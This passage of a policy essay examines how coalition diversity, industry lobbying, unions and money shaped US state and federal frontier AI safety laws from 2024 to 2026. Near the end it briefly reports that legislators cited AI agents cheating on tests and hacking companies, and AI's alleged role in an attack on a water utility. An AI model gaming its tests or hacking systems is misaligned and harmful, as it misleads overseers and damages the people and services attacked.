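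Sheer numbers did not help. The same comparison for the number of organizations, a difference of about 43, *lowered* the chance by 10.8 points. This does not mean that each extra supporter does harm, because a new supporter changes several things in the model at once. If supporters already outnumber opponents, and we leave campaign money aside, adding one supporter from an industry or cause new to the coalition changes the log-odds of committee action by

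*0.0331 (new interest) − 0.0163 (larger lead) + 0.0219 (more groups lobbying) − 0.0181 (less even contest) = +0.0206*

The odds therefore rise by about 2 percent. If the industry is already on the list, the first term disappears and the odds fall by a little over 1 percent.

In Lorenz's main model, the estimated effect of going from low to high campaign money is about a third of the effect of the same change in diversity, and it falls just short of statistical significance. Lorenz calls money's influence negligible, which is slightly too strong.

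Diversity is also much less important than who sponsors the bill. A bill from a minority-party member outside the committee would need 76 additional interests to match the advantage of one from a majority-party member of the committee. Diversity made a difference only for the majority party's bills, and only when no single party controlled the House, the Senate and the White House. That makes sense if chairs use diversity to judge which bills could survive in a divided government. The examples in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, a summary for general readers, fit this finding badly because they come from 2017, when Republicans controlled all three. Lorenz points out there that the failed health care repeal had more varied opponents than supporters, and that the successful tax cut had more varied supporters than opponents.

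Lorenz warns that the classification his measure uses makes support for Republican bills, which have traditionally favored industry more, look much more varied than support for Democratic ones. This bias matters for safety bills because a list of banks, retailers and manufacturers can score as highly varied even when its members share one objection to regulation.

A bill can also fail after it gets through committee. PIPA, the online piracy bill, had unusually varied supporters and cleared its committee easily, but it never got a floor vote.

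### Letters to California committees

When a California legislative committee considers a bill, its staff list the organizations that have written letters for or against it, which can include groups that cannot afford lobbyists. Cohen and colleagues studied 1,914 state Assembly bills from 2001 to 2020 on subjects affected by climate change, including water, energy and farming. They sorted the letter writers into 44 types, such as environmental citizen groups and agricultural trade associations.

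They measured variety by the *effective number* of types, which gives less weight to a type that sends only a few of the letters. Suppose a bill has ten letters of support, six from one type and one each from four others. The squares of the shares add up to 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40, and the effective number is 1 ÷ 0.40 = 2.5, although five types took part. The full index also rewards the number of letters:

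*index = ln(N + 1) × √(S + 1)*

*N* is the effective number of types, and *S* is the number of supporting letters from organizations that are not frequent lobbyists. A bill with no supporting letters scores 0.

Most bills scored between 0 and 7 on the index, and the predicted chance of leaving committee rose from about 52 percent at 0 to 84 percent at 7. Some of that rise must come from having any letters at all. The index also mixes the variety of letters with their number, so an energy bill with 51 letters of mostly one type scored 7.01 and a poultry bill with 23 more varied letters scored 7.03. When Cohen and colleagues separated the two, variety still mattered, but that version of the model predicts a rise from 40 to over 99 percent, which is too steep to take literally. Variety stopped mattering once at least ten frequent lobbyists had written in support.

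Bills that drew more lobbying were less likely to leave committee. Bills that lobbyists ignored left committee more than 80 percent of the time, while those with 50 or more reports of lobbying had almost no chance. The state's records do not give the lobbyists' positions, and the count of reports probably exaggerates the link. It stops when a bill leaves committee but covers the whole session for a bill that fails, so failed bills had longer to accumulate reports.

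### Coalitions that lobby agencies

After Congress passes a law, an agency usually has to write the detailed rules, and anyone may comment on a draft. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar studied comments that several organizations had signed together. Her sample, described in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), covered about 350 rules from about 90 agencies between 2005 and 2015. She estimated each coalition's influence by how much of its comment's wording reappeared in the final rule.

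Coalitions that combined different kinds of organizations, such as a company and an advocacy group, had much more influence than others. Coalitions that paired left with right, as an alliance of the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Rifle Association would, had no such advantage, and neither did those with business members or more resources. Shared wording is imperfect evidence of influence, because an agency may have favored a change before anyone proposed it.

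Dwidar's result seems to confirm Lorenz's, but they measured different things.

| Study | What counts as variety | Do the groups have to cooperate? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | Number of industries and causes, supporters minus opponents | No | A congressional committee takes up the bill |
| Cohen and colleagues | Mix of issues and kinds of organization, weighted by number of letters | No | The bill leaves a state committee |
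| Dwidar | Different kinds of organization among the signers of a comment | Yes, they sign together | The final rule uses the coalition's wording |

Only Dwidar tested whether left-right alliances help, and she studied agency rulemaking, where they were least likely to matter. An agency can issue a rule without votes from both parties, but most bills need them to get through the Senate. So her finding is weak evidence against left-right alliances for AI legislation, though it does count against the idea that officials are impressed simply by seeing longtime opponents sign the same letter.

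### Does varied support cause success?

Promising bills attract varied supporters, so varied support may be a result of a bill's good chances rather than a cause of them. Baumgartner and colleagues found that organizations decide whether to work on an issue partly by judging its chances. A trade association may ignore a bill for years and endorse it once a hearing looks likely.

Lorenz acknowledges that a bill's progress may well attract more groups, and he controls for their number. He says there is no evidence that progress attracts new kinds of groups, or that those groups would mostly be in favor. He is therefore assuming that it does not, and this assumption matters more because of how his sample was selected. MapLight researched bills that had moved forward or appeared in the news, about 9 percent of all bills. Committees approved about 21 percent of the bills with recorded positions,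 compared with 7 percent of all bills. Lorenz expects this selection to make the effect of diversity look smaller than it is, but it could also exaggerate the effect if MapLight's researchers looked harder for supporters of bills that were already moving.

Changing a bill's text can also bring it both varied support and success. The 2013 chemical bill gained Republican and industry support when its sponsors accepted limits on state laws. Counting its supporters afterwards would show a diverse coalition, but much of that diversity came from the concession. The same may be true of many bills in these samples, and none of the models measures what the sponsors gave up.

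Experiments avoid this problem, because the researcher decides who supports what. In *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress*, LaPira (2013) recruited congressional staff in Washington for a simulation of lobbying on health policy. He varied whether the coalition promoting an issue was credible, and whether it argued from evidence or values. Staff gave priority to the issues that credible coalitions promoted. Evidence also raised an issue's priority, but only among staff who ruled options out on a single criterion instead of weighing their strengths against weaknesses.

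The experiment shows that who supports a bill can affect what staff choose to work on. It does not show that variety makes a coalition credible, and staff gave up nothing by choosing priorities in a simulation. LaPira's dissertation, *Is it who says it, or what they say?*, starts from the idea that staff who do not specialize in a subject rely more on who is speaking. If so, coalitions should matter most on technical subjects that few staff know well. *Limits of Lobbying*, which covers field experiments in state legislatures, reports that policy information can change legislators' positions, but that legislators are cautious when it comes from lobbyists.

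### Could someone isolate safety rules?

None of these samples separates technical safety regulation from other policies, such as tax breaks and farm subsidies. The 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied happened to include a few safety rules. One was a law requiring federal rules against needle injuries in hospitals, which passed without a vote against it. Another was an EPA rule on sulfur in gasoline, which environmentalists and carmakers supported against oil refiners. The carmakers had an interest in the rule because the alternative was to redesign their engines. Both cases fit the idea that varied support helps, but two cases are too few to test it.

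Kimball, Baumgartner and colleagues (2012), in *Who cares about the lobbying agenda?*, classified the same 98 issues by subject and found that 21 percent concerned health and 13 percent the environment. Sorting bills this way would not be enough, because bills about hospital payments and drug testing both fall under health. Researchers would have to read each bill to tell them apart.

Lorenz's sample is probably too small to show whether the diversity effect holds for safety rules. If 5 percent of his bills were safety rules, there would be about 240 of them. The standard error of his diversity estimate would grow from 0.0087 to about 0.039, which is larger than the estimate itself (0.033), so an effect of that size would usually go undetected. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 2,600 safety bills. If 5 percent of the 26,000 bills from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin were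 safety rules, those states would supply only about 1,300. Researchers would need more states or more years, and they would have to classify the organizations by interest. They should also count only the positions that groups took before the committee acted. This would exclude groups that joined late, but it would not account for concessions in the bill's text.

An experiment could deal with both. In *More than Mere Access*, Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2022) surveyed 436 congressional staffers and varied who was making a request, which shows that a sample of that size is possible. A similar survey could describe the same safety bill to every staffer but randomly vary its listed supporters, for example unions alone, unions with insurers, or unions with some of the regulated companies. It would show which alliances make staff more willing to recommend the bill, though not whether a committee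 chair would schedule it.

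## State laws on frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

Four recent state bills on frontier AI come close to a natural comparison, though no large sample isolates safety laws. California's governor vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a successor, SB 53, a year later. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. All four bills deal with the same danger, Democrats ran all three states, and the same senator wrote both California bills. The bills differed in many other ways, so comparing them can rule out some explanations for their outcomes but cannot establish a single one.

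| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | Vetoed September 2024 | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Signed July 2026 |
| **Threshold** | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
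| **Main duties** | Safety plan and shutdown ability before training; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and risk summaries; report incidents | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53, plus yearly audits |
| **Outside audit** | Required | Cut | Cut | Required from 2028 |
| **Maximum fine** | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
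| **Final votes** | Senate 30–9, Assembly 48–16 | Senate 29–8, Assembly 59–7 | Senate 58–1, Assembly more than five to one (June 2025 text) | Senate 52–5, House 110–0 |

### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis, describes the June version. It required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The developer then had to test the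 model and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check on customers who bought enough computing to train such a model.

The maximum fine rose with the cost of the computing used for the model. If that computing cost $1 billion, the first fine could reach $100 million and later ones $300 million.

The committee's staff called these requirements "not onerous" because developers already claimed to do much of what the bill required. Many in the industry disagreed. OpenAI said the federal government should handle the issue. Meta, which lets anyone download its models, feared the bill would harm open-source development. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. Prominent Democrats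 also opposed it, including Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco (Fortune, 2024). Before the Assembly voted, eight members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill.

The bill's supporters included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI. At least 113 current and former employees of the leading laboratories signed a letter to Newsom supporting it.

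In a July letter, Anthropic said that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but it asked for changes to the bill. Wiener made many of them in August. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reports that he removed a perjury penalty, dropped a planned regulatory division and softened the legal standard. He also removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred, a change Anthropic had suggested, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Russell Wald of Stanford's AI institute, who still opposed the bill, thought the changes were "more about optics than substance".

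The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the final text 30 to 9 (CalChamber, 2024). Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He did not mention the fines or the shutdown requirement.

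### What changed in SB 53

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do not explain why he signed SB 53. If he had vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it singled out the biggest developers, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added one based on revenue, so its main duties fall on fewer companies. As opponents of SB 53 pointed out, the experts Newsom appointed after the veto had advised against thresholds based on a company's size.

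Wiener's new bill started small. Its first version protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* records no timely opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May 2025. That vote is no evidence of support for safety rules, since the bill did not yet contain any. Wiener added them in July, after Newsom's experts had published their report, and in September he cut them back. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the main cuts:

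- Independent audits, which would have started in 2030, disappeared.
- The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.
- The attorney general lost the power to change which companies the law covers.

Under the final law, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It must then follow the framework, publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Smaller companies that train models above the computing threshold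 have lighter duties. The law does not require a shutdown mechanism or approval before training or release.

These cuts reduced the opposition but didn't end it. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association moved to "oppose unless amended" and thanked Wiener for the improvements. The Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill outright. Anthropic endorsed the bill, contrasting its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

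SB 1047 and SB 53 both won majorities in both chambers, with almost identical final Senate votes, but the governor vetoed SB 1047. By 2025 he had commissioned the report that SB 53 drew on, and Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*) that his office had helped shape the last amendments. SB 53 also imposed lighter duties and faced weaker opposition. The lighter duties probably mattered most, because they help to explain both the governor's involvement and the weaker opposition.

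### How New York lost its audits and Illinois kept them

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. It was stricter than California's SB 53, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated over the bill for months, then signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would soon amend it. The amendments of March 2026 brought the act close to SB 53. They kept the 72-hour limit but cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. An earlier version included whistleblower protections, but the act does not, according to a comparison by CSIS.

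Accounts differ on when the audit requirement was removed. CSIS says it appeared in the initial version, met fierce opposition and was gone from the signed text. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the legislature passed the requirement and negotiators quietly removed it afterwards under heavy industry influence.

Illinois moved much faster. SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill about predatory loans. In May 2026 senators replaced its whole text with rules for frontier AI, and both chambers passed it that month. The only no votes came from five Republican senators. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

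The main novelty is that, from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own framework. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

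TechNet, the Chamber of Progress, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and NetChoice opposed the audit requirement. Writing for NetChoice, Bos (2026) argued in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that companies would have to hire auditors who did not exist to apply standards that no one had written. She asked the legislature to drop the audits, or at least study their feasibility first. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said nothing in the first draft would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor.

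An auditor doesn't need a general theory of AI safety to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, though Bos had a point about standards. The more serious weakness is that companies can easily keep vague promises. NYU Stern notes that in some frameworks, companies say only that they "may" seek outside advice, which no one can usefully audit. Yearly audits could even encourage companies to promise less. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, acknowledged that a company could follow its framework exactly and still release something dangerous.

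Several factors may explain why the audits survived in Illinois. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, reports that amendments delayed the audits until 2028 and specified who could perform them, which met some of the Republicans' objections. Anthropic and Senate Republicans were among those who had asked for changes, and OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. Illinois also had less to lose than California, which was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to Newsom's veto message. Callander's theory predicts that an industry will have less influence where fewer voters depend on it, but the Illinois record contains no evidence that legislators reasoned this way.

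Illinois also gave up a proposed requirement for plans to protect children from harm by chatbots, which was in a House bill, HB 4705. Senator Mary Edly-Allen had sponsored a Senate version but switched to SB 315 because of what she called "recommendations and red lines" in the negotiations, according to Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*. Moore does not say whose red lines they were. Anthropic had supported the stricter House bill.

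### Did the laboratories capture the laws?

Worries about regulatory capture predate all of these laws. During the fight over SB 1047, Fortune (2024) reported that some people expected regulation to serve a few large developers, and that many distrusted Altman's request to Congress for rules. When OpenAI opposed the bill, *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a post on the forum LessWrong, invited critics to withdraw the claim that it would give the big companies a permanent monopoly. That reply is fair for 2024 but less useful for 2026, when OpenAI endorsed SB 315.

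The critics' best evidence is the content of the laws. Anthropic told California legislators that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Each company writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification. In Illinois, Anthropic and OpenAI both hired lobbyists in the state capital and took part in private negotiations over the package. Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania, who called SB 315 a positive step, wondered whether such modest standards would become the long-term norm. If they do, the companies will have helped limit how strict regulation becomes, as well as helping to set its minimum requirements.

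The laboratories also gained things that cost the public little or nothing:

- **A uniform standard.** The three laws have nearly the same definitions and thresholds, and the California and Illinois laws also stop cities from adding rules of their own. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", because the states are creating the national standard.
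- **A path to pre-emption.** Each law allows a state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. Illinois will do so only if the federal rule also requires audits. As chemical makers did before 2016, the laboratories say they would prefer a single federal law.
- **Publicity.** Anthropic sent representatives to the signing in Illinois and said it was proud to have been the first laboratory to support the bill.

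Defenders of the laws can answer that a company can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead. Anthropic made this argument for SB 53, and it would apply equally to Anthropic. The laws also punish false statements about catastrophic risk, give the state information it never had, and protect employees in California and Illinois who report dangers. Illinois's audits go beyond what the other two states require of any laboratory. Most of the organized technology industry fought the audit requirement to the end, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the industry wrote its own rule.

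The companies had a great deal of influence over what the laws left out, and no law has yet passed that all the leading laboratories opposed. But the record does not support a charge of regulatory capture, because if the companies had controlled the result, Illinois would not require audits. It is too early to know whether the agencies that enforce the laws will come to depend on the companies for expertise.

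### Can a law that exempts small firms hurt them?

These laws are badly designed for keeping out newcomers, the use Stigler would expect large companies to make of regulation. A company that trains no model above 10^26 operations has no duties under them. A company that trains such a model and earns less than $500 million a year must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but needs no framework or audit.

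In Illinois, Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, argued that a small company could cross the computing threshold by adapting a larger company's open model. A court might agree, because the definition counts some later training together with the original run, but the company would still owe only the lighter duties. Kudon also said that $500 million is no longer much revenue for a growing AI company. If a framework, the staff to run it and an audit cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.01 percent for one with $50 billion. The laws therefore favor the smallest developers but could put medium-sized ones at a small disadvantage.

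In California, the Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups made the opposite complaint, that SB 53 wrongly left out small developers. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model. The text of the laws supports their complaint better than Kudon's.

Raising rivals' costs is a more plausible motive among the largest companies. Anthropic said that SB 53 would create "a level playing field", meaning that competitors that had published less about safety would have to catch up. This benefits Anthropic and is also a purpose of the law, and Yandle's theory allows for both. But by the test applied to his other examples, the evidence is mixed. SB 1047 failed although Anthropic had come to favor it cautiously, and SB 53 became law with Anthropic as the only leading laboratory on the official list of supporters. A law could evidently pass in California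 without OpenAI's endorsement, though its endorsement may have helped the audits survive in Illinois.

### How much unions and voters mattered

Labor support was not decisive in 2024. SAG-AFTRA was one of the most prominent supporters of SB 1047, and many of its members signed a public letter for the bill. The Verge reports that Newsom had just signed two other AI bills, on digital copies of performers, at the union's headquarters. Those laws protected actors' jobs, but he vetoed SB 1047, which the actors said was "about protecting everyone".

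Labor's support for SB 53 was broader. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists the state's AFL-CIO federation, the Service Employees International Union and the Iron Workers as supporters, alongside children's groups, the University of California and many AI safety organizations. Lorenz found this kind of varied support useful in Congress. Unions also got three of the 14 seats on the body that will plan CalCompute. But the list shows only who took a position, and there is no record of what else the unions did or whether they changed any legislator's vote.

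The CSIS and NYU Stern accounts of New York describe bargaining with the industry and do not mention unions. The Illinois coverage does not mention unions either, and the advocates it names are Secure AI and the Transparency Coalition, small groups with technical staff.

Evidence of public pressure is also thin. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article on SB 1047, mentions three polls of Californians by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation. The polls did not prevent a veto. In Illinois, legislators of both parties said they did not want to repeat their mistake with social media. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, cited a mass shooting and an attack on a water utility in which he said AI had played a part. He also cited Anthropic's decision that spring to withhold its Mythos model from the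 public. These events may have made it easier to vote for the bill, but none of the accounts describes voters demanding it.

On September 3, 2026, the five main sponsors of the three laws asked the laboratories directly to agree at once on a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify, and to keep it until safety research had overtaken the race for more capable systems (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. They said the framework would not replace government action, but that governments would probably be too slow. None of their three laws allows a state to delay a model.

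## The federal fight over AI rules: alliances, money and public opinion

In May 2025, four months before California's governor signed SB 53, the US House of Representatives voted to bar states for ten years from enforcing almost any law written specifically for AI. The ban was a short passage in President Trump's budget bill, which the House passed by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted yes, said afterward that she had not known about the ban and would have voted no if she had.

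The proposed pre-emption came with no federal rules to replace the state laws. The alliance that defeated it was one of the broadest in the history of technology policy, but it has not yet passed a law of its own.

### How the moratorium lost 99 to 1

Supporters of the ban, known as the moratorium, had good reason to expect a win in the Senate, because a budget bill needs only a simple majority there and Republicans held 53 seats. Opposition grew once people learned what the bill contained. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* lists opponents including left-wing senators such as Edward Markey and Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives, and populists such as Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser.

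They had different reasons. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, pointed out that her legislature had just passed a law to protect children from AI and would not meet again for two years. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors did not want to lose the power to protect their citizens. Bannon did not think technology companies should go a decade without rules.

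Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort to keep the moratorium, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. It would have cut the ban to five years and spared some state laws, including those on child safety, as long as they did not burden AI too heavily. Blackburn abandoned the deal after Bannon and others protested to her office. Three other Republicans, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, already opposed the moratorium. Together with Blackburn and all 47 Democrats, they had 51 votes against it.

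Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The count greatly overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. The outcome had depended on a handful of Republicans.

### Later versions of the ban

In November 2025 Republican leaders tried again to block states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to put the ban in the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but left it out in December after state officials and members of both parties objected. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

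Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the administration still needed Congress. In March 2026 the administration published a framework for legislation. Under it, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, but could not regulate the development of AI, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*).

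In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the first serious compromise, similar to the 2016 bargain over chemical regulation. Their draft Great American AI Act would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have had to disclose more about their models, and federal officials would have written rules for audits.

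More than 130 groups signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter asking Congress to reject the draft. They included large unions such as the Service Employees International Union and the American Federation of Teachers, along with Common Sense Media, Public Citizen, the Writers Guild of America West, anti-trafficking groups and parents' foundations. The AFL-CIO did not sign under its own name.

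The groups mainly argued that nobody can separate the development of AI from its use. A state may forbid a chatbot to help someone make a biological weapon, but the company can obey reliably only by training the model differently, and it would then say that the state was regulating development. That claim could protect the company even if it would lose in court, because a state attorney general with a small budget might never bring the case. This is a strong objection to the June draft. The groups also wrote that the draft would not require any company to make its product safe. They wanted Congress to set minimum rules and let states go further.

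Some specialists in frontier AI viewed the draft more favorably. LawAI, a legal research group, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but still advised Congress not to pass it without narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the pre-emption in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other original cosponsors.

| Proposal | What states could not do | Main exceptions | Federal rules in return | Result |
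|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Enforce AI laws for ten years | Laws that apply to all technologies alike | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Enforce AI laws for five years | Some child-safety and other laws | None | Collapsed before the vote |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Regulate AI development for three years | Rules on how people deploy AI | Disclosure and audits | Frontier rules moved to the FRONTIER Act |
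| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Add their own rules on frontier AI disclosure, audits and incident reports | Laws on children, use of AI and general conduct | Disclosure, audits, outside verification, emergency orders | Sponsors revising it |

The new bill is stricter than the state laws it would displace. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas New York and Illinois cap fines at $3 million. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers, who could see unredacted records at any time. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, and then in renewable 90-day periods.

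The change in scope could also split the alliance that beat the moratorium. Parents' groups and unions would keep nearly all the state laws they care about, so they would have less reason to fight. The groups that worked for SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would lose the power to strengthen those laws, but would get federal duties that no state has enacted.

### What each possible partner wants

The moratorium's opponents only had to agree that states should keep their powers. To enact a federal law, they would have to agree on what it requires, which agency enforces it, and what happens to state laws. Their stated demands overlap less than their votes in 2025 suggest.

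Unions mostly want protection at work. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO published an AI program that included stronger bargaining rights, limits on employers' harmful uses of AI, copyright protection and training. Catastrophic risk was not one of its priorities. Some unions have supported frontier rules, as in California, but a federal law limited to frontier models would give most union members little of what their leaders have asked for.

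Parents want rules for chatbots and other products that children use. Matthew and Maria Raine, who sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son's suicide, testified to Congress in September 2025 about his conversations with its chatbot. Conservative family organizations, such as the Alliance for a Better Future, work on similar concerns. Many of these groups could accept federal pre-emption if it left child-safety laws alone. The White House offered a trade close to this over the Kids Online Safety Act.

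Faith groups disagree about AI itself. Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 said they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly, not to slow down. Joe Allen, who works with Bannon, told Woolf that building an intelligence greater than the human mind was among the most "blasphemous endeavors" a person could undertake. The ministers could support disclosure rules that Allen would find far too weak.

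Members of Congress who work on security mainly want the government to see dangerous models before the public does. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, with daily fines for violations (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The administration chose a voluntary review instead. In August 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, and four colleagues asked it to explain how it judges whether a model is a security risk (Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). Warner has said pre-emption makes sense in the long run, but only with conditions (Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed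 too dangerous*).

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Employees are credible witnesses because they know how the systems work and may suffer for speaking out. But they are too few to matter as voters, and their proposal depends on other countries cooperating.

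The laboratories are divided over enforcement. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out principles for a law that would:

- require risk assessments of models that companies use only internally;
- let the government test models and block the training of dangerous ones;
- place outside evaluators inside the laboratories, as bank regulators do with large banks;
- stop models that reach dangerous levels of capability without matching safeguards;
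- impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the waiting period to itself. Amodei also wanted federal law to be mainly a floor, and said following it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay that also called for limits on how capable AI becomes, but they proposed no waiting period and gave the government no role in enforcing the limits.

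David Sacks, who shaped the Trump administration's hands-off policy, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The charge has some basis, since Anthropic has already adopted parts of the plan and its competitors would have to catch up. But a company trying to control its regulator probably wouldn't ask for lawsuits, stricter state laws and an agency that could stop its own training runs. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. In September, Sacks had told AI companies to slow down on their own if they wished, and Speaker Mike Johnson had said the companies were responsible for making AI safe (Saunders (2026), in *Mike Johnson Told the AI Companies to Regulate Themselves*).

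The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 was the most serious effort to turn this opposition into a shared program. Its signers included Bannon, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice and former Joint Chiefs chairman Mike Mullen. They called for keeping humans in control, preventing concentrations of power, protecting children and families, preserving liberty and holding companies legally responsible. They also wanted a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

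The declaration shows that people from opposite ends of politics can agree on more than states' rights. But it is a statement of principles, and nobody had to concede anything to sign it. Legislators would still have to decide where to set thresholds, which agency to put in charge and what happens to state laws. The declaration's central demand also goes much further than any frontier AI law that a state has passed. Lorenz's findings on varied support don't apply directly to a left-right alliance either.

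### The money and the 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees fought over AI in the 2026 congressional elections. They used super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, and each network had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife were also among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

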